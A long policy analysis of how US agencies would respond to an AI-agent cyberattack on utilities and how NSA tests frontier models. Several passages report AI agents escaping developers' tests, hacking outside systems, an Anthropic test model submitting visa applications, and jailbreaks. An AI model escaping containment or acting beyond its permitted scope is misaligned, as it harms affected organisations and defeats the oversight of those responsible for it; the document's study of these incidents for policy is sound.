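Officials must also decide how serious the incident is. In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to a fictional scenario in which criminals used FlowGPT, a government-backed model, for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. American officials have PPD-41's definition, but they could still argue over whether serious harm is "likely". In the example, the FBI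 and the Department of Energy end the argument early by requesting a Cyber UCG.

The FBI also asks the large American developers whether they have seen anything similar, though they don't have to answer. One developer finds a group of matching accounts. Two hospitals in the blackout are running on backup generators, so the developer reasonably believes that lives are at risk and uses the emergency exception to give the FBI some of the prompts without a warrant. The FBI sends the developer a preservation letter for the rest.

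The developer now has to choose between closing the accounts and leaving them open while the FBI watches. The FBI might learn more about the attackers by waiting, but more towns could lose water. Federal responders cannot make the choice for the developer, and the developer closes the accounts that evening. The AI agents stop because each step depends on the model, but the changes they made inside the utilities remain.

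### Hour 72: Thursday

The Cyber UCG now meets twice a day, with the FBI, CISA, ODNI, Energy, the EPA and the Pentagon. The contractor read CISA's alert, searched its network and found traces of the agents on Wednesday morning, so its report to the Pentagon is due on Saturday. If CIRCIA's rule were in force, the first utilities would have to report to CISA by Thursday evening. The developer's records connect all ten victims, but neither rule would require the developer to report anything.

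Several agencies want those records, for different reasons. The FBI wants a complete set that will be admissible in court, and has served a search warrant. CISA wants a short list of the AI agents' methods that it can send to other utilities the same day. The Pentagon needs to know which files left the contractor, and NSA wants to know where the operators signed in from.

The hospitals have power again, so the emergency exception no longer applies. Because only the FBI has a warrant, the developer's lawyers tell CISA to ask the FBI. The FBI can share what it has, but it may hold back a detail that would show the attackers how much investigators know. The agencies could agree on one joint request and one contact at the developer. The Cyber UCG is the obvious place to arrange this, though it cannot force an agency to agree.

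Andrew Faulhaber's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by CSIS, proposes a physical operations centre for the Cyber UCG, where civilian, military, intelligence and state officials could work together even if digital communications failed. In the example, officials in one room could probably settle the dispute over the logs in an hour, but CISA would still depend on records the FBI had obtained.

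NSA has intercepted a message suggesting that the attackers plan to return, but this finding is classified and the engineers at the water utilities have no security clearances. They receive only an unclassified list of internet addresses to block, with no explanation. A manager deciding whether to reconnect a treatment plant would badly want to know about the message. Officials could remove the sensitive details or give one employee a temporary clearance, but either would take time, and the utility might reconnect the plant first.

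### Day 7: the following Monday

Nearly everyone has power again, though two towns must still boil their water. The FBI suspects a criminal gang, but some intelligence analysts suspect a foreign government, partly because the AI agents targeted a Navy supplier.

That uncertainty would affect almost every decision about retaliation. Starting in spring 2025, the research organisation RAND ran an exercise four times with officials, former officials and analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

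The players' plans depended on whom they blamed, and some plans ruled out others. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help locking down networks if a rogue agent had. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

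Each run lasted only two hours, and the scenario was far more extreme than this example. But the players ran into the attribution problem before they learned about the rogue agents, so the finding does not depend on that part of the scenario. In this example, officials can keep repairing systems and warning other utilities while they wait for better evidence about the attacker.

Politicians, meanwhile, want the model switched off. A similar shutdown happened in June 2026, after the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Even parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

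Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that the restrictions could slow the people who fix flaws, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and then fixed them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, called the restrictions a "very blunt instrument" and feared that they would push foreign customers towards Chinese models.

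A suspension would make the most sense if the attackers kept opening new accounts faster than the developer could close them. In the example, the agents stopped on Tuesday, and responders at three utilities are using the same model to find out what the agents changed. The developer voluntarily pauses new accounts and keeps existing customers connected, which seems the better choice given those facts.

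The government would still have to decide whether to trust the developer's account of what the model can do. The officials in the European exercises had no reliable way to check the company's assessment, which they thought might be biased. CAISI can offer a second opinion, but only if the developer gives it access.

### Day 30: Wednesday

The number of known victims has risen from ten to 16, which is normal as investigators search more networks. For example, ten days after OpenAI first disclosed its models' escape, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the incident had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had initially said.

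The FBI now believes a criminal gang was responsible. It has not publicly named its two suspects, who are in a country that will not extradite them. The Cyber UCG closed on day 26, so its internal review is due by day 56. The FBI still leads the investigation, while the utilities run their own recovery with voluntary help from CISA.

The developer has complied with the warrant, and prosecutors may later need an employee to confirm that the records are genuine. Officials have also asked why the developer's monitoring did not catch the accounts sooner. It can decline to explain, although that would look bad.

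Two water utilities are still running equipment by hand because replacement parts have not arrived. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, found in an infrastructure exercise that operators needed to prepare for weeks or months of disruption. One participant said, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." The exercise was not specifically about AI, but a utility whose staff have run pumps by hand for a month would have the same problem whether or not the attackers used AI.

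### If the attacker is a foreign state

The FBI and CISA would keep their roles, while NSA and Cyber Command could do more abroad. The White House would make more of the important decisions. More of the evidence would be classified, so the utilities might learn less about their attacker than in the criminal case.

The contractor might also matter more than the blackout. On July 21, 2026, members of two House committees played the U.S. government in a simulated Taiwan crisis against Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Both sides spread a limited number of tokens across ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that schedules cargo. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the lawmakers strengthened the main transport hubs, it moved to the less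 protected logistics software that the military relied on.

The agent was trying to gain time while Washington worked out what was happening, and did not need to cause lasting damage. A single game with tokens cannot predict what Beijing would do, but it is a reason to ask, on day 7 of the example, whether the attackers blacked out three states to hide what they were doing at the Navy supplier or to delay the response to it.

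European defenders have had mixed results against AI-enabled attacks. In June, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described a NATO exercise in which NATO teams successfully defended infrastructure in two of three scenarios and won narrowly. A German officer said the Ukrainian teams worked faster and had stronger AI skills.

### If the model is open-weight

On Tuesday, the developer would have no prompts to give the FBI and no accounts to close. The agents would keep running until the utilities shut them out one by one or investigators found the computers running the model. CISA's work would become more urgent because nobody could stop the whole attack at once.

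The dispute over the logs would largely disappear, along with much of the case for suspending the model. The developer could stop offering downloads, but the attackers would already have a copy. The developer could still help as an expert, for example by testing how the model behaves on equipment like what the utilities use.

Officials in the European exercises faced this change halfway through. In the first part, they could put pressure on the model's developer. In the second, an open-weight competitor appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards, and Shamir and colleagues found that the government lost the leverage it had held over the first model. The players had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was to such attacks, so they could not tell which systems to protect first. American officials would need that assessment before the attack began.

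### If the agent escaped from a developer's own test

Now suppose the attack on the utilities was unintentional. The developer was testing a new model, and its agents escaped. The company would be the source of the attack, the best witness to it and possibly a suspect. PPD-41 has no category for a company in this position.

The attack might go unnoticed for longer at its source. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that OpenAI's agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. Once the developer in the example realised what had happened, it could stop the agents and hand over its test logs, but it would have to worry about lawsuits and criminal charges.

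This could bring the FBI and CISA into conflict within hours. CISA would want the developer's engineers to explain everything they knew so that the utilities could undo the damage. If the FBI treated them as possible suspects, the engineers would be wise to hire lawyers before talking. A company cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Prosecutors could agree not to use certain early statements against the engineers, though negotiating that agreement might delay CISA by a day.

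Someone would also have to decide who investigates the developer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its own review, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The security company CrowdStrike helped it check what its models had done on its own and other companies' networks. OpenAI also worked with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. These outsiders made the review more credible, but they relied on OpenAI's cooperation and could not compel it.

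The government's public role was small. The White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No Cyber UCG appears to have formed, which was reasonable for a limited theft of data. Leaving the developer to lead the inquiry into its own conduct would have been much harder to defend if the agents had blacked out three states.

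### Exercises with AI companies

CISA has practised working with AI developers. Its industry partnership held two exercises in 2024, and the second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the aims included finding opportunities to share information about incidents involving AI-enabled systems. CISA published the finished playbook, which is voluntary for companies, in January 2025.

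On April 27, 2026, the Army hosted 14 senior cybersecurity executives at the Pentagon for its own exercise on using AI to improve cyber defence, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI also runs preparedness exercises for its own teams but has not published detailed results.

There appears to be no published exercise in which the FBI, CISA, a group of utilities and a developer had to work out who gets the logs and who decides when to close an account. An FBI agent, a CISA analyst and the developer's lawyers could find many of the problems in an afternoon with one made-up set of records, without simulating a blackout.

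## NSA's role in testing frontier models

NSA also deals with AI developers when no attack is under way. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, made the NSA director responsible for deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should ask developers for early access, which they can refuse.

### What section 3 asks for

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of AI models and a voluntary framework for early access. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI.

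Clause (a) requires the agencies to build and maintain a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set the threshold a model has to pass to be a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order does not explain why the benchmark is secret. One reason is that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model on them, which would spoil the results. The tasks might also reveal hacking methods that NSA itself uses.

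The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. In the White House text, "such a determination" could mean the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to cover decisions on particular models. NIST, CAISI's parent, helps design the tests but is not on this second list of offices to consult, so it has no guaranteed say about any model.

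Clause (b) allows a developer under the voluntary framework to ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

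The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a preview before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and software companies on March 1, 2027, and to everyone else on April 15, the government could have it from January 30, 75 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

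The choice of partners matters because a bank that gets the model early can find and fix its own security flaws before criminals have the same tool. Anthropic made the final choice for Claude Mythos Preview. The order directs the government and the developer to "collaborate" but does not specify who decides if they disagree. A developer could presumably withdraw, since the arrangement is voluntary.

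Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause limits only that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and within two weeks the government had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an official leaked a model's secrets during the 30 days, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order, though it might have a claim under another law or its agreement with the government.

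### A label that developers cannot refuse

When the order came out, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that NSA labels models using a test that a developer can neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense. The order provides no appeal, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its model scored.

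Developers cannot opt out of NSA's assessment, but the order attaches no duty to the resulting label. A developer whose model qualifies can refuse early access and release the model on the planned date. Breaking Defense concluded that developers cannot opt out of NSA's "oversight", which is therefore a strong word for the assessment. Officials use the label mainly to decide which models to request early access to. It also identifies models that CISA might help hospitals, community banks and utilities use for defence.

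The "covered frontier model" label could still affect a company indirectly. An insurer or foreign customer might take it as a warning, and a security company as a recommendation. These effects are hard to judge because NSA does not appear to have publicly named any such model as of December 5, 2026.

NSA would also have trouble assessing a model that a developer kept from it. It could test the public version after release, but that version's safeguards might block many of the hacking tasks. The score would then show what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and might understate what someone who stole the weights could do.

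### How the task came to NSA

The Commerce Department was testing models before NSA was. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept testing voluntary.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's staff had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them, an attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. Commerce's testers did this without a classified benchmark, although finding flaws in a product is different from measuring how well a model can attack other systems.

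Mythos made the intelligence agencies more interested in testing models. By May 2026 they disagreed with Commerce over who should do it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. White House officials were by then planning a voluntary framework in which NSA might run classified tests before models were released. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

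Trump then called off a May signing ceremony for the order, saying he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

The White House AI adviser David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier text, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying a release. The text otherwise seems to have changed little, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described it as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. The dispute appears to have been much more about how long the government could hold a model than about which agency should examine it.

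Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote that the order elevated NSA and the Treasury to "central oversight roles" and marked a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the White House was curbing CAISI's role. CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its test results.

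Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and that the government let it publish its research as far as possible.

Budd called NSA's expertise critical and was not trying to end its role in testing. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and AI companies, and that American businesses learn about unsafe Chinese models through CAISI's work. His letter cited two CAISI evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He set no deadline for a reply, and it is unclear whether he received one.

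### The framework in practice

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but officials could publish the framework itself without declassifying anything. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

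This makes even the basic safeguards hard to check. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property, but only people who have seen the framework know what those rules are. A small developer deciding whether to take part would have to ask the government for terms that its largest competitors had already reviewed.

Some developers are outside the programme altogether. The White House told the major companies that the programme would not include open-weight models, Defense One reported. The article gave no reason, though officials may have thought that NSA could download such a model once it was public. NSA would then have no early access to the model, and neither would the banks and utilities that might have served as trusted partners.

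The framework excludes open models, which responders have the fewest ways to stop. Section 3 defines a covered frontier model by its abilities, so NSA could perhaps still designate an open model, but the developer would have no framework for offering early access.

CAISI had published evaluations of some of these models. If the reported ban on publication remains in place, American utilities and small businesses will lose an official source of information about what freely downloadable models can do. NSA might have that information but be unable to share it with them.

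Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models," after the White House had begun carrying out the order. He said many conversations were taking place with frontier-model developers, but he did not name them or say which models NSA was using or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. His remarks do not show that the early-access programme had started.

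### Using a model, testing it and supervising its maker

"Access" could mean several things, as Defense One pointed out. NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these would make NSA the company's supervisor. The distinctions are easy to lose when one agency does more than one of these jobs:

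| | Using a model | Testing a model | Supervising its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Do the agency's own work faster or better | Measure what the model can do | Check how the company behaves and make it correct problems |
| NSA's basis | Contracts and other agreements | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 | No general authority |
| What the developer can refuse | The contract | Early access, but not the designation | NSA has no general power for it to refuse |
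| What is known as of December 5, 2026 | NSA has reportedly used Mythos | The framework exists, but no results are public | NSA has not publicly claimed this role |

NSA's use of models is the best documented. A New York Times report cited by Defense One said the agency was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. NSA had this access during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its models. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge had temporarily blocked parts of that action.

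National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed days after the executive order, also encourages this kind of use. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said the aim was to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. In May, the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks.

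NSPM-11 calls for "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* listed the FBI, ODNI and the Office of the National Cyber Director among the agencies that should maintain these partnerships. All three would help respond to a major attack, so the partnerships could be useful long before anyone needed a model's logs. An FBI agent who already knew the right engineer at a developer might get an emergency disclosure in an hour instead of a day.

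The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI systems that the military depends on. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. They can waive this requirement for up to a year at a time.

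These terms give the government influence over developers that supply it. They could discourage a company from restricting how the military uses its model, and a company that earned a lot from government work might be more willing to join the testing programme. But a contract for a classified system does not let NSA inspect the developer's public service or decide when the developer releases its next model. A company with no government contracts would have even less to lose by refusing to be tested.

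The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for how their people use AI. Kosiba similarly said that a human at NSA would always have to check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. These commitments cover the government's conduct but do not specify who checks the conduct of the companies.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which mostly leaves the companies to check themselves. The name comes from an executive order Trump signed that day, which told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

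Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks or enters systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
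3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

Actual incidents supported the concern about unintended hacking. By then Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that a model had gone beyond its test environment.

None of the four layers gives NSA or any other agency a role. An outside auditor could be valuable after an escape like the one at OpenAI, where the company chose who reviewed its conduct. But the accord would still let the company choose its auditor, and it does not require anyone to publish the findings.

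Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it contains no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord itself gives the government no way to make a signatory carry out its audit.

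In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief AI officer, argued that self-regulation could be effective, but that safety, security and public trust would require working with others, including the government. That seems right for cyber threats in particular, because a company's auditor can examine its controls but will rarely know how a foreign intelligence service plans to use the company's model.

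### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on October 4, is supposed to provide the government's side of this collaboration. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Clayton oversees NSA's intelligence work but does not run the agency. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term.

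Three other officials lead it with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. These reports do not name NSA's director as a member.

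*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. Stan reported that the group had no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot issue a subpoena, but it can ask a developer for information, and a request from a group that reports to the president would be hard to ignore. Its members also keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's FTC, for example, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation METR over the escaped agents, and formal demands for information were expected within weeks.

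*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks that covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

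The task force's leaders nevertheless sounded like regulators that week, warning AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. This could fill part of the gap that CIRCIA leaves when a customer misuses a model. However, a Pentagon official, rather than CISA, would be designing the main channel for such warnings, so a report might reach the military before the agency responsible for warning water utilities. The administration does not appear to have published rules for the system as of December 5, 2026, so it is unclear who would receive the reports or what would happen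 to a company that did not submit any.

This system is the closest the administration has announced to supervision by intelligence and military officials, but no legal duty backs it. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the group as focused on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where banks and regulators worked on risk models together. He said the group would also consider what Congress might do.

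The comparison with finance makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank regulators can examine a bank's books, fine it and restrict its business, so a bank has good reason to take discussions with them seriously. Clayton has none of those powers over an AI developer.

Clayton's influence has still grown. He and Cairncross were supposed to run a working group on the accord, but since November Clayton has also been acting National Cyber Director. Section 3 requires NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model. For now, NSA's director must therefore consult the person who also oversees the agency's intelligence work, which weakens one of the few checks on the designation.

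### Should NSA run the tests?

NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian tester like CAISI does not. Suppose a new model can break into a particular kind of industrial controller. If Chinese hackers can already do this, the model adds little to China's abilities but could still help criminals. If nobody has done it before, the danger is much greater. CAISI could measure the model's success rate, but might need classified intelligence to know which case applies.

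NSA also employs specialists in breaking into well-defended networks, who can design realistic tests and recognise when a model has found something new. Supporters of CAISI can reply that NSA could provide this expertise without controlling the result. Its specialists could help write tests for a civilian agency to run in a secure building, and CAISI could hire more people with security clearances.

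An older case shows why the public had good reason to want both NSA's secret expertise and an independent check on its advice. In the 1970s NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the Commerce Department adopted for protecting unclassified data. Outsiders suspected the agency of weakening part of the design. Around 1990, academics published a new way of attacking such ciphers and found that the suspected part resisted it well. IBM, which had designed the cipher, and NSA had known about the attack all along and kept it secret. But NSA had also favoured a shorter key, and by the late 1990s a purpose-built computer could find that key by trying every possibility.

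The most serious objection to NSA testing frontier models is that the agency gains from flaws that others want to fix. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could use it for spying, and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Unknown hackers published the tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. In May, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

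Early access to models could create this conflict on a larger scale. In 30 days with an unreleased model, NSA might find hundreds of flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use. Section 3 does not require NSA to report them to the software's makers or to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for such flaws. The section mentions limits on the government's "use" of the model, which might confine NSA to testing, but the framework that would contain those limits is unpublished.

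NSA's defenders can point out that it does report flaws, as it did with Windows 10 in 2020. Under a policy that the White House published in 2017, a panel of several agencies weighs whether the government should disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The panel is a real check, though NSA provides its secretariat and most of its decisions are secret. It would also struggle if models began to find hundreds of flaws. A simple improvement would be to require NSA to disclose any flaw it finds in widely used American software during early access, with exceptions only if approved at cabinet level. Developers might be more willing to take part if they knew NSA would not use their models to stockpile flaws before release.

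Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the benchmark is any good. If it were too easy, NSA would label harmless models, and if it measured the wrong skills, a dangerous model could go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Mingyan Liu's article also noted that the government had published no criteria for trusted partners, so a company could not tell whether it was eligible.

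Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for partners.

The second proposal is easy to support, since criteria for choosing a bank or a utility need not reveal anything about the benchmark. The first would help, but the centres Liu names do much of their work for the Pentagon, NSA's parent department. They would be independent of OpenAI or Google but less so of the agency whose work they were checking. The extra review could also use up much of a 30-day window.

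The lack of an appeal matters less for now because the label imposes no duties. It would matter much more if Congress or an agency later tied restrictions to the label, such as a delay before release or a ban on foreign customers. A company could then lose a great deal of money because of a score it had never seen. Congress could let judges review the label in private, as they do with some classified decisions. A quicker option would be to let a developer's cleared employees see the result and ask officials who had not run the test to review it.

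NSA's involvement could also hurt American companies abroad. A European government might hesitate to use a model that an American spy agency had held for a month before release, even if NSA had only tested it. The company could deny that NSA had changed anything, but if the testing framework were unpublished, it would have little evidence to show a sceptical customer. Published terms and results signed by a civilian agency would be more persuasive.

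Budd and Himes, who belong to different parties, both wanted the two kinds of agency involved. Section 3 allows for that. NSA could keep the tasks that would expose its methods, while CAISI did the rest of the testing and published what a utility or a software company could safely know. The administration could arrange this without a new law, starting by lifting any ban on CAISI's publications.

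## Powers the government could use to compel a developer

A developer can refuse the early access that Executive Order 14409 asks for. After an attack that blacked out three states, officials might no longer accept a refusal. No federal statute gives an agency general power over AI models, so officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for exports, sanctions, war production, government purchasing and telephone networks. In 2026 the Trump administration used export and purchasing laws against Anthropic and threatened to use a war production law.

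| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it could require | How long it lasts | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | A risk that sensitive technology reaches dangerous foreign users | A licence before foreigners can have a model | Until Commerce withdraws it | The developer, but not by the usual route |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | President, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, largely from abroad | An end to dealings that involve a foreign interest, and records of them | One year, renewable | Anyone the order harms |
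| Defense Production Act of 1950 | President, mainly through Commerce | A need of national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Government orders filled first, and answers to questions | Until the order is filled or withdrawn, if Congress keeps renewing the act | The developer |
| Section 3252 of title 10 | Defense secretary | A risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system | Exclusion from sensitive military contracts | No fixed end | The developer, in a district court |
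| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Head of the agency that is buying | A similar risk to that agency's systems | Exclusion from the agency's purchases | No fixed end | The excluded company, in the D.C. Circuit |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 | President | For wire networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Closure or government control of communications facilities | Up to six months after the threat ends | The owner, who can also sue for compensation |

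### Export controls

The Commerce Department can use export controls without an attack or a declared emergency, which makes them the quickest of these tools. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export".

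Commerce usually publishes export controls as rules, but it can also impose one privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is hard because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. The company would have to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or had plainly gone beyond its powers.

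### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

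The letter did not mention American customers, but a company that cannot check each customer's nationality has to block all users. Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

Commerce and Anthropic explained the order differently. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, which the company considered minor and also present in other models. Both explanations could be true, since a jailbreak would help a foreign intelligence officer who had an account. But if other companies' models had the same weakness, it is unclear why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting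 Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

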